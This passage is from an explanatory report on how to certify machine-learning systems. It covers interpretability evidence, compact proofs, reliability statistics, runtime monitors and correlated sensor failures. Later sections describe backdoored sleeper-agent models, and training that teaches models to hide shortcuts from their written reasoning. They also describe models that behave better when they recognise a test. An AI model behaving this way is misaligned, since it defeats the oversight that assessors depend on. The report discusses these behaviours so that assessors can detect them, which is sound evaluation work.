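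An AI system could likewise produce hundreds of machine-checked theorems about the delivery vehicle's camera network. The assessor would not have to check the proofs, but would have to read every theorem and judge whether it matters for the safety of people in the street. As proofs become easier to produce, that reading becomes a larger share of the work.

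## What partial understanding of the network adds to the evidence

A verifier treats the camera network as a formula, but nobody can formally state the most important property to prove, that the network reports every person. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the trained weights do. If engineers understood the whole computation, an assessor could review it much as assessors review source code. In practice engineers understand only parts of it, so the assessor has to decide how much a partial explanation adds to the evidence.

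In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that many researchers assume understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested. They add that researchers often accept an explanation because it seems plausible.

Certification needs a stricter standard. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network does, and complete to the extent that it covers everything the network does. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) breaks faithfulness into two conditions engineers can check. Agreement means the explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone alters the input. Validity means the model's training included alterations of this kind.

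Suppose the camera network gives a score of 0.9 for "person ahead", and an explanation attributes 0.6 of it to the person's legs. If engineers cover the legs, the score should fall to about 0.3. If it stays at 0.85, the explanation is wrong. But if they cover the legs with a grey rectangle and the network never saw grey rectangles in training, the score might fall because of the rectangle, so a fall would be weak evidence for the explanation.

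### Models built around named concepts

Some models compute their answers from named concepts such as "pedestrian", either through a concept bottleneck or through fixed rules. With fixed rules, the explanation of the last step is faithful by construction, because the system does derive its answer from the concepts. Marra and colleagues point out that such an explanation does not cover how the network arrived at the concepts. The delivery vehicle's log could correctly record that it braked because the "person ahead" signal was on, without anyone knowing what in the image had turned the signal on.

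Completeness depends partly on how well the concepts match people's labels, and in the dashcam tests described earlier the match was poor even after training with concept labels. It also depends on whether anything besides the named concepts affects the answer. Engineers can test this by setting a concept by hand and checking whether the answer changes as it should.

If the network passes named signals such as "person ahead" to the formal rules, an assessor can trace a failure to the rules or to the network. For example, if a vehicle didn't brake for a person and "person ahead" was off, the network failed to detect the person.

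### Heatmaps

Heatmaps and similar methods, known as input attributions, score each part of the input for its influence on the output. For an image, they highlight the influential areas. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) note in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* that a highlighted area does not show whether the network used an object's shape or its texture. If the area around a person's legs is highlighted, the network may be responding to the legs or to the pavement between them.

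Some heatmaps are not faithful at all. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones, and several popular methods still produced nearly the same picture. Fresz and colleagues describe a "disagreement problem", in which different methods explain the same decision differently and nobody knows which is right. A dishonest developer can exploit this weakness to get almost any explanation they want, even from established methods. Explanations can also mislead when used honestly. For Kumar's earthquake model, the explanation ranked groundwater last at a site where the model had violated the groundwater specification.

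Each heatmap covers one decision, so inspecting 1,000 of them means looking at 2% of the delivery fleet's encounters on a single day. That can be enough to notice that the network often reacts to pavement, which engineers can then test directly, but it is far too little to conclude that the network never reacts to anything it shouldn't.

### Rules extracted from neuron activations

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that looks for rules inside the network. The tool runs the network on many examples and records the activity of the neurons in one layer. A standard learning algorithm then searches for patterns that always go with a particular output, such as "if neurons 3 and 12 are on and neuron 7 is off, the network answers 2".

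Engineers can measure each rule's precision and coverage on new examples. Precision is how often the rule is right when a case matches its pattern, and coverage is the share of relevant cases that match the pattern. The table gives results for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits and for CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, on the task of telling cars from trucks. Every rule had 100% precision on the examples used to find it.

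| What the rule predicts | Precision on new examples | Coverage of new examples |
|---|---|---|
| The network correctly answers 2 | 94.7% | 18.4% |
| The network correctly answers 5 | 100% | 78.2% |
| The network misreads a digit | 80.0% | 30.0% |
| CLIP is right | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| CLIP is wrong | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The rule for 5 is the most impressive but explains little, because it comes close to restating the answer. It concerns the last layer, which has ten neurons, presumably one per digit, and it mostly requires the neuron for 5 to be high and the others to be low. The rule for 2 is more informative because it concerns an earlier layer, but it leaves more than four-fifths of the 2s unexplained.

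The figures give little support for the potential that Gopinath and colleagues see in the CLIP rules. The percentages imply that the new examples were 100 images CLIP got right and 49 it got wrong. Someone who always guessed "right" would therefore be correct 67.1% of the time, slightly more often than the rule. The algorithm had 263,168 neuron values per image to choose from and only 348 images to learn from, so it could easily find coincidental patterns.

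The tool can also pass a rule to a verifier. The verifier proved the rule for 5 in 15 seconds, for all images and neuron values within the ranges seen in the matching training examples. For the rule for 2, it ruled out only six of the nine wrong answers before time ran out. When a proof fails, the tool tries smaller regions, ending with a single training image, for which the proof always succeeds. An assessor should therefore ask how many images a "proved" rule covers, since it can be a large set or just one.

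Even a proof over a large region only links neurons to outputs. It could prove that the camera network reports a person whenever certain neurons are on, but not that a person in a wheelchair turns them on. These rules may be most useful for writing other proofs. Gopinath and colleagues suggest splitting a hard proof into two steps, showing first that the inputs of interest produce a pattern of neuron activations, and then that the pattern produces the right output.

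### Features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reconstruct the network's computation. Barez and colleagues reserve the term for work that examines a model's internals and intervenes on them to establish cause and effect. For example, engineers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect from the network's internal activity whether the image contains a person. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, engineers have to change that activity and see whether the output changes.

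Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to describe the first network's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list, hoping that each feature has one meaning. A circuit is a set of features and connections that together perform a task.

A common way to measure completeness is to replace the network's real activity with the version rebuilt from the features and see how much worse the network performs. The score is

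1 − (error with rebuilt activity − original error) ÷ (error with activity removed − original error)

If the error is 2 in the original network, 10 with the activity removed and 2.8 with the rebuilt version, the score is 0.9 even though the error is 40% above the original. The score is also an average, so it can hide failures on rare inputs.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measured this on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. A crosscoder, which describes all the layers with one shared list of features, scored above 0.9 in the first layer but only 0.13 in the last, so its features captured little of what the last layer contributed.

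The study also tested a simpler explanation that kept only the strongest feature at each neuron. In the second layer, this preserved 10% of what the full set of features recovered. Rewarding the crosscoder during training for relying on one feature at a time raised the share to 63%, but a stronger reward halved what the full set recovered. Developers who optimise an explanation for readability may therefore get one that covers less of the model.

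Circuit tracing goes further and maps how features influence each other. According to *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), it first builds a replacement model out of features, then draws a graph of their influences for one prompt. The graph describes the replacement, so it can be consistent and still misdescribe the original. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, therefore tests its graphs by switching off features in the original model. An assessor should insist on the same test, because an experiment on the replacement would match the graph whether or not the graph is accurate for the original.

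*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces such tests with proofs, including proofs that a circuit stays faithful over a whole region of inputs. The proofs come from α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, so they are limited to networks that the verifier can handle.

### Compact proofs

A proof can also test how good an explanation of a network is, because someone who understands the network should need fewer calculations to prove that it works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 151 small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

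There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, without any understanding of how the networks work. To improve on exhaustive testing, Gross and colleagues worked out the method the networks had learned. Each network attends more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times more for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to.

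The network's output is a weighted mix of contributions from the four input numbers, and the largest usually dominates. If no smaller number can make the answer wrong by itself, even when repeated, no combination of smaller numbers can either. A proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the one in the last position (where the network produces its answer), and one other. If the proof also assumes the worst-case order, fewer than 200,000 cases remain.

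Even shorter proofs work out the worst case for each part of the network separately instead of checking all these combinations. The table compares some of the 102 strategies that Gross and colleagues tried.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
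| Treat parts of the network separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The shortest proofs rely most on understanding of the networks, but they give weaker guarantees because the explanation simplifies what the networks do. Among some proofs of similar length, guarantees were higher for networks that fitted the explanation better, although the trend was loose.

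*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to assess any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it. Their main advantage for certification, which no heatmap shares, is that the guarantee remains valid even if the explanation is false. A bad explanation only makes the guarantee weaker.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to settle a disagreement about how certain networks work. The networks take two ways of rearranging five objects and compute the result of doing one after the other. Two earlier teams had described different algorithms for such networks, but Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either description. They combined elements of both into a new description, which gave a proof that ran three times faster than trying every input and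 guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. For the rest, either the explanation is incomplete or the proof is too pessimistic. Both earlier explanations had seemed reasonable to experts, and the networks had only one hidden layer and a task that mathematicians understand completely.

### Why compact proofs have not scaled

One obstacle is that researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* addresses this by showing how to construct a proof from any crosscoder. A bigger obstacle is the part of the network that the explanation leaves out.

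A proof has to assume the worst about whatever nobody understands. Suppose an explanation is off by at most 0.01 at each layer, and each layer can at most double the error it receives. The limit on the total error then grows according to

new limit = 2 × old limit + 0.01

After 12 layers, the error bound is 0.01 × (2¹² − 1), or about 41. The real error might be under 0.1, because errors usually cancel or fade, but the proof cannot rely on this unless someone explains why they do.

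Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in networks with one layer. The pattern of attention in these networks has one main component, about 620 times as large as the next, so ignoring the rest does little harm. But when they simplified each of the underlying matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the error limit was orders of magnitude too high, so the guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small.

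The crosscoder proofs have the same weakness. They give informative limits for some individual layers of the story-writing model, but nothing useful for the model as a whole. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might estimate typical errors instead of assuming the worst. That could extend the method to larger models, but it would then produce an estimate, not a guarantee.

### Whether certification should require explanations

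The European Cockpit Association, which speaks for pilots, wants a strict rule. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade press article on proposed EU aviation rules, it calls black-box systems, "whose inputs, processing, and decision-making cannot be understood or tracked", unsuitable for safety roles in aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. It argues that people must be able to examine a system after a failure, and that calling something AI does not justify a lower level of understanding. (The EU regulator's own objectives for explainability are less absolute.)

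Others think evidence about behaviour can be enough. Marra and colleagues write that explanations may be optional where people already trust a model sufficiently. Both views came up when Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners in Germany, Austria and Switzerland in early 2024. One group expected explanations to matter little for certification, either because performance thresholds already exist or because explanations of complex systems are too unreliable or complicated to help. The other group, which included many who had used explanations successfully, wanted them to count as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification.

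Almost all the interviewees agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without studying users. They reported successes in finding errors and biases during development, but many doubted that explanations create justified trust among users. Two also raised the problem that assessors check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, but generally assume that the evidence is correct. An explanation can be incorrect without anyone having lied, and no procedure exists to catch this. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own contacts, so it is better evidence of which arguments experts make than of how many experts hold each view.

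The pilots' rule is too strict for some systems. Nobody can interpret the weights of the collision-avoidance networks that Christensen and colleagues studied, but the combined system gives the right advice for every entry in the table, so explaining the weights would add little. The braking layer is similar, because its proof holds for any driving policy. In these cases people understand the requirement and the mechanism that enforces it, which is arguably the kind of understanding pilots need.

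The rule is more convincing for the camera network. That network has no complete specification to check against, so the behavioural evidence has to come from a sample, and a model can behave well on the sample for the wrong reasons, as happens with reasoning shortcuts. Barez and colleagues describe a more extreme case from 2024. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, and an assessor who tested only with 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. Yet probes of the models' internal activity detected when the behaviour had been triggered, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

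This is a good argument for looking inside, but the researchers had planted the defect themselves and knew how to check whether a probe had found it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a malicious developer can hide a defect so well that no efficient inspection can find it, assuming certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. The network behaves normally until someone with a secret key slightly changes an input to produce whatever output they want. For some simple types of network, no efficient inspection can find the defect even with access to every weight.

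The theorem implies that neither explanations nor tests can be relied on to expose such a defect. It concerns deliberate sabotage, so it does not imply that accidental defects are equally well hidden. An assessor should want to know who trained the network, on what data and under whose control, because examining the finished network cannot fully replace that information.

Requiring an explanation without requiring a test of it could also make certification worse. Developers would supply plausible explanations, and assessors might give them too much weight. It would be better to require that every explanation offered as evidence come with predictions about the original network and the results of testing them. For example, if a developer claims that the camera network recognises people by their outline, engineers can test whether it still detects people in unfamiliar clothing and misses them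 when something hides their outline.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This looks like the most convenient kind of explanation, because anyone can read it. An assessor could search a customer service agent's written reasoning for signs that the agent was trying to get around a rule.

Such text is useful only while it reflects what the model does, and training can stop it from doing so. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and the text looks the same in both cases. Barez and colleagues report a similar effect in the experiment with the planted security holes, where training against the bad behaviour often made the models better at concealing it.

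A shortcut in the model's written reasoning is good evidence of a problem, but the absence of shortcuts there is weak evidence that there is no problem, and even weaker if training rewarded reasoning that showed none. An assessor should therefore check the training records, as well as the developer's own account, to find out whether any part of the training graded the written reasoning.

Researchers are looking for ways to check a model's account of itself against its internals. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) compares the internal components that matter when a model makes a decision with those that matter when it reports on that decision. If the report is faithful, the two sets should overlap. The average similarity between them was 0.34 for models that reported faithfully and 0.08 for those that did not. In the faithful models, both the decision and the report depended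 most on layer 38, while in the unfaithful ones the decision depended most on layer 49.

The difference between the groups is clear, but scores vary a lot within each group. The standard deviation among the faithful models was 0.26, so a faithful model one standard deviation below its group's average would score 0.08, the same as a typical unfaithful one. The method may help researchers compare ways of training models, but it is not yet reliable enough for an assessor, who has to judge a single model.

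When an agent's tool calls pass through a gate, its written reasoning matters less, because the gate blocks a forbidden refund whatever the agent writes. The reasoning is more useful for assessing conduct that no rule covers, such as misleading a customer in a reply, where the assessor would have little other evidence from inside the model.

### Claims that a partial explanation can support

A partial explanation works well for showing that a flaw exists. Suppose heatmaps suggest that the delivery vehicle's camera network relies on pavement to detect people. Engineers edit the test images to put the same people on grass, and detection falls from 98% to 60%. This shows that the network relies on a wrong cue, even if the heatmaps misrepresented how it works, because the evidence comes from the experiment and the heatmaps only helped engineers choose what to test.

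Partial understanding of the network is also enough for several other tasks. Engineers can use a partial explanation to choose which images to collect next, or to check whether a repair removed a known fault. After a collision, investigators can use the recorded concepts and internal activity to form theories about the cause and test them on the network. When the company retrains the network, engineers can check whether a circuit they understood in the old version still works in the new one.

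Showing that no wrong cue exists is harder, because the claim also covers the part of the network nobody has explained. Suppose engineers could fully explain how the network handles 99.9% of encounters. With 50,000 encounters a day, 50 would remain unexplained, and those could include all five people the network misses each day. To support this claim, an explanation would have to cover the rare cases that cause accidents, which also have the fewest examples to learn from.

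Partial understanding cannot on its own establish that the network contains no hidden behaviour, that it will recognise every kind of person, or that it will work outside the conditions in which engineers studied it. It could support such claims only as part of a proof that assumes the worst about everything left unexplained. Researchers have written such proofs, called compact proofs, for networks that pick the largest of four numbers, but the method is still far from working on a camera network.

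## Testing and monitoring what cannot be proved

No proof or explanation can yet establish that the delivery vehicle's camera network misses only 1 person in 10,000. Testers have to estimate the miss rate across all encounters by counting the misses in a sample. The statistics are fairly simple, and the main difficulty is getting a sample to which they apply.

### Bounding a miss rate

Suppose the network misses a person with probability *p* in each encounter, and that the result of one encounter has no bearing on the next. The chance of *n* encounters without a miss is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher miss rate would make a clean record even less likely:

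*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Scholz (2007) derives this shortcut, known as the Rule of Three, in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial*. To support a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the vehicle needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss.

The 95% means that a network that misses exactly 1 person in 10,000 would pass about one such test in 20. The probability that a network that passed is good enough is a different figure, which also depends on how many bad networks developers submit.

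If the network misses one person during the test, the tester has to add the chance of exactly one miss and solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05. The bound rises to about 4.74/*n*, so the vehicle needs about 47,400 encounters. The table also gives the chance that a network missing only 1 person in 100,000 passes each test.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed to support 1 in 10,000 | Chance that the very good network passes |
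|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 97% |

A developer with a good network may therefore prefer the longer test, but the tester has to choose the row in advance. If they plan for 30,000 encounters but extend the test to 47,400 whenever they see one miss, a network that misses exactly 1 in 10,000 has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Submitting many networks has a larger effect. With ten separately trained networks of this quality, the chance that at least one passes the 30,000-encounter test is about 40%.

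A network that always reports a person never misses anyone, so the tester also has to measure false alarms. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this for software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills. The tester sets the age threshold just high enough to catch every underage customer in the test, then measures how many adults get through without a check. In a simulation with 600 underage customers, one very inaccurate estimate pushed the threshold to 26.9 years, and only 71% of adults got through without a check. For the delivery vehicle, the measure of false alarms would be how often it brakes when nobody is there.

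The 3/*n* bound still holds if the tester sets the camera's threshold after the test, at the lowest score that any of the *n* people received. The miss rate can then exceed *p* only if none of them came from the lowest-scoring share *p* of all people, which again has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues warn that choosing the threshold after the test could make the result too optimistic. Their warning applies if a developer also discards an awkward image or picks the best of several networks.

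### Failure rates too low to test

By the same rule, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single machine. Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot demonstrate such low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the average wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years when testing one unit and 114 years when testing 10,000 at once.

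Repairing faults as they appear is not enough, because reliability improves more and more slowly. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault after it caused a failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures.

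Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that after *t* hours without a failure, an observer with no prior knowledge should give the system only a one-half chance of lasting another *t* hours. Justifying a higher estimate requires evidence from outside the test.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to add such evidence without claiming too much for it. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the assessor states only a partial belief about the failure rate, and the method finds the least favourable probabilities that agree with it. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure, before any test, that the camera network misses at most 1 person in 100,000. In the worst case, the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 with probability 90%, and just above 1 in 10,000 with probability 10%. The first kind of network has a 92% chance of completing 8,300 encounters without a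 miss, and the second kind 44%. After a clean test of that length, the probability that the miss rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 is

0.9 × 0.92 ÷ (0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.44) ≈ 95%

The prior belief replaces more than two-thirds of the 30,000 encounters, so it needs a good justification. Under another of Littlewood and Strigini's formulas, eight successes in eight similar projects would justify 90% confidence that the ninth will succeed. But each of the eight earlier networks would have needed about 300,000 encounters to show that it missed at most 1 in 100,000, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two networks are.

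Large fleets have made some low crash rates measurable. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. They called it impossible to drive the distances needed before selling such cars. By June 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Its rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 0.01 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The insurers' research institute IIHS studied about 50 million of the company's miles, and its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers.

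This is strong evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths, because even a record without any deaths would only just show, at 95% confidence, a rate no higher than the human one. The cars also drove these miles after they were allowed on public roads without drivers, so the miles could not have informed the first decision to allow that. The delivery company is in an easier position because its target for the camera is far less demanding and it can collect encounters by mounting the camera on vehicles that people drive.

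### What the sample has to be like

The bound assumes independent trials, but video frames from the same encounter are not independent. If the camera network processes 50 frames in each encounter, 30,000 frames come from only 600 encounters, and the bound is 1 in 200. Encounters are not fully independent either, because a network that misses one person in heavy rain is more likely to miss the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model this by letting the system's chance of failing depend on whether its previous run failed.

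The encounters also have to represent the operational domain. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) calls dataset bias an unsolvable problem. That seems right for a system meant to work anywhere, because nobody can list every possible scene and sample from the list at random. But it is too pessimistic for a vehicle restricted to certain streets, because the tester can pick streets and hours at random and record everyone the vehicle meets.

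Such a sample still contains few people from small groups. If wheelchair users make up 1% of encounters, 30,000 encounters include about 300 of them, and a record with no misses supports only the claim that the miss rate for that group is at most 1 in 100. Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take 3 million ordinary encounters, or 30,000 arranged with wheelchair users. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) recommends including rare cases and weighting them by how often they occur in operation, so that they don't skew the average.

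Durand and colleagues use the example of a runway detector that may miss one runway in 10,000 approaches. They would give the test set to a separate team and never show it to the developers. Otherwise the developers could tune the network to those images, and the test would no longer predict how the network handles new ones.

The network must also stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested. A company that retrains its camera network every week would need 30,000 new results a week. The company can run old recordings through the new network, but if developers keep using the results to choose between versions, the recordings gradually become training data.

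The remaining assumption, that the labels are correct, is easy to overlook. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four widely used image datasets, with at least 11 people judging each object. In Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the original labels missed 11.1% of visible objects, and the new labels still missed 3.8%. Many of the missed objects were small, partly hidden or in crowds, so these rates would be lower for people close to a vehicle. But even 3.8% is 380 times the miss rate the delivery company wants to demonstrate.

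If the labels omit a person whom the network also misses, the test counts no error. People in dark clothes at dusk are hard for both annotators and cameras to see, so these omissions may well hide the misses that matter most. Wrong labels can also make the test count errors that the network did not make. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that, on a set of difficult photographs, 31% to 37% of the errors of the five most accurate models were on images that its judges considered mislabelled. For the delivery vehicle, a second sensor or a person walking the route would give better labels than annotators looking at the camera's images.

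Records of real driving may also lack details needed to assess safety. Suppose a log covers 50,000 decisions and lists four failures without distinguishing misses from false alarms. If two were misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 1 in 7,900 decisions, and if all four were, it is about 1 in 5,500. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that assessors who try to use such incomplete logs cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. False alarms are also hard to identify afterwards, because a vehicle that brakes and stops safely leaves no record of what would have happened without braking.

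### Generalisation bounds

Developers usually have far more training images than test images, so a guarantee based on training results would be convenient. A generalisation bound provides one by giving an upper limit on how much worse a network can do on new inputs than on its training data. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines the generalisation error as the chance of a wrong answer when each input occurs as often as it does in operation.

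Training searches through a huge number of possible networks, and some of them might fit the training images by luck. Suppose there are *M* possible networks and the chosen one makes no errors on *n* training images. With 95% confidence, its error rate on new images is at most

(ln *M* + 3)/*n*

With only one possible network, ln *M* is zero and the bound reduces to the Rule of Three. But a network with a million weights, each stored in 8 bits, is one of 2^8,000,000 possibilities. With a million training images, the bound on its error rate is about 5.5, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

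Researchers get better bounds by showing that the trained network has a much shorter description. If 10,000 bits were enough to describe it, the bound would fall to about 0.7%, or 1 error in 144 images. That guarantee is valid, but a separate test of 30,000 encounters could support an error rate about 70 times lower.

The developer has to fix the method of description before seeing the data. Otherwise, *M* does not count all the networks that training could have produced. The training images must also be independent and come from the same conditions as the new images. If they all come from dry days, the bound does not apply in the rain, even if the description is short.

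### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a safety margin to a finished network's answers. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a person, and engineers measure the true distance for 999 people it did not train on. They rank the 999 errors from the largest underestimate to the largest overestimate, and find that the 990th is an overestimate of 0.8 m. They then subtract 0.8 m from every new estimate. If the network estimates that someone is 12.5 m away, the braking layer uses 11.7 m and brakes, because that is within its 12 m limit for a speed of 10 m/s.

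If the next person comes from the same conditions as the 999, the true distance is at least the corrected one with a probability of at least 99%. This is because the network's error for that person is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and in 990 of them the error is no worse than 0.8 m. The argument does not depend on how the network works, so it holds even for a bad network, though a bad one would need a much larger margin.

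The probability is an average over all conditions. If the margin is always sufficient in daylight but only 90% of the time at dusk, and a tenth of encounters happen at dusk, the overall figure is still 99%. Engineers can calculate a separate margin for dusk if they have enough examples from dusk. A change in conditions, such as a new camera lens or the first snow, invalidates the ranking argument.

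Engineers can also set the detection threshold with conformal prediction. If they use the lowest score among 9,999 people as the threshold, the chance of missing the next person is at most 1 in 10,000. This takes a third as many people as the Rule of Three because the guarantee is weaker. It limits only the average miss rate over all the sets of 9,999 people the engineers might have drawn. In some sets even the lowest score is unusually high, so the threshold misses more people. Scholz calculates that treating 1/(*n* + 1) as an upper bound after a clean test gives only 63% confidence, and the same figure applies here.

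### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

All these guarantees lapse when conditions change, so engineers add runtime monitors to detect the change. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs scores each image and triggers a fallback, such as slowing down or switching to a backup controller, if the score exceeds a threshold. One common score is the distance between the numbers that one of the camera network's last layers computes for the image and those it computes for the training images. Engineers set the threshold so that, say, 99% of ordinary images fall below it.

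That choice fixes the false-alarm rate at 1% but does not determine the miss rate. Suppose 50 of the fleet's 50,000 daily encounters are unfamiliar, and the monitor detects 90% of them. It raises 45 correct alarms, misses 5 cases and raises about 500 false alarms, so about eleven in twelve alarms are false. A higher threshold would cause far fewer unnecessary stops but miss more unfamiliar scenes.

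To measure the miss rate, testers must choose unfamiliar images, and the result depends heavily on their choice. Detecting that a photograph of a kitchen isn't a street is easy, but detecting an unusual mobility scooter on a familiar street is much harder. A low miss rate on kitchens is therefore almost no evidence about the miss rate on scooters. An assessor should ask which unfamiliar things the developer tested, and have someone else choose a few more.

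No such monitor is perfect. The National Academies explain that a network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so a new kind of object may differ from known ones in ways the network does not represent. If the camera network represents a person in a wheelchair much as it represents a shopping trolley, a monitor that uses the same representation will classify the scene as familiar and miss the network's error.

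Monitors that check whether the vehicle is still in its operational domain have the same weakness if they depend on the camera. A network that detects fog from camera images can make mistakes, and fog is one of the conditions in which images are hardest to interpret. A satellite position or a windscreen rain sensor is better, because its errors have little to do with the camera's.

### Sensors that fail together

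A second sensor can greatly reduce the miss rate, but the reduction depends on how often it misses people the camera also misses. Suppose the camera misses 1 person in 10,000 and a heat sensor misses 1 in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person in 1 of 10 million encounters. If the heat sensor misses 1% of the people the camera misses, the combined rate is 1 in a million, ten times higher.

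Engineers speak of common-cause failure when one condition defeats several components. It can undermine the calculation even if neither sensor affects the other. Suppose all the misses of both sensors happen on wet evenings, which account for 1% of encounters. On those evenings the camera misses 1 person in 100 and the heat sensor 1 in 10, which gives the same overall rates as before. Both then miss the same person in

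1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 100,000 encounters

The two sensors fail together 100 times as often as independent sensors would, although on any given wet evening their failures are independent. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in programs written by separate teams, which tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A shorter test can easily miss such a pattern. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Joint failures are then about 1,000 times more frequent than they would be if failures were independent, but a test lasting 100 years would probably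 not produce one.

Testing the sensors separately does not save any work either. To show that the heat sensor misses at most 1% of the people the camera misses, testers need about 300 people whom the camera missed and the heat sensor detected. If the camera misses one person in 10,000 encounters, this takes 3 million encounters, as many as a direct test of the combined miss rate of 1 in a million. The fleet would need 60 days to collect them.

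A developer can make independence more plausible by choosing sensors that work on different physical principles and training their networks on different data. An assessor still should not multiply the two miss rates to estimate how often both sensors will miss. A more cautious approach is to look for shared causes of misses, such as rain, dirt, a common power supply or the same labelling mistakes, and test both sensors together under each.

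### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the camera network, a large language model may be able to detect that it is being tested, because test tasks often have invented company names, tidy files or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. Some models write in their reasoning that a task may be a test. If a model behaves better when it identifies a task as a possible test, the test results no longer represent ordinary use, and running more tests does not help.

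Suppose a customer service agent completes 30,000 simulated tasks without misleading anyone. If it recognised 99% of them as tests, only the other 300 are evidence about how it behaves when it thinks the customer is real. The upper bound on its rate of misleading customers then rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. In practice, nobody knows which tasks the model recognised, so the assessor cannot calculate the weaker bound. The models that Hubinger and colleagues trained to hide security holes are an extreme case of this problem.

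A model can recognise a test without saying so. Testers can therefore replay real requests, with customers' details removed, so that the text contains fewer clues that it is a test. They can also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in a random sample of real conversations. If it misleads customers more often in the real conversations, the assessor should disregard the test result, whatever the cause of the difference.

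## Putting the evidence into one argument

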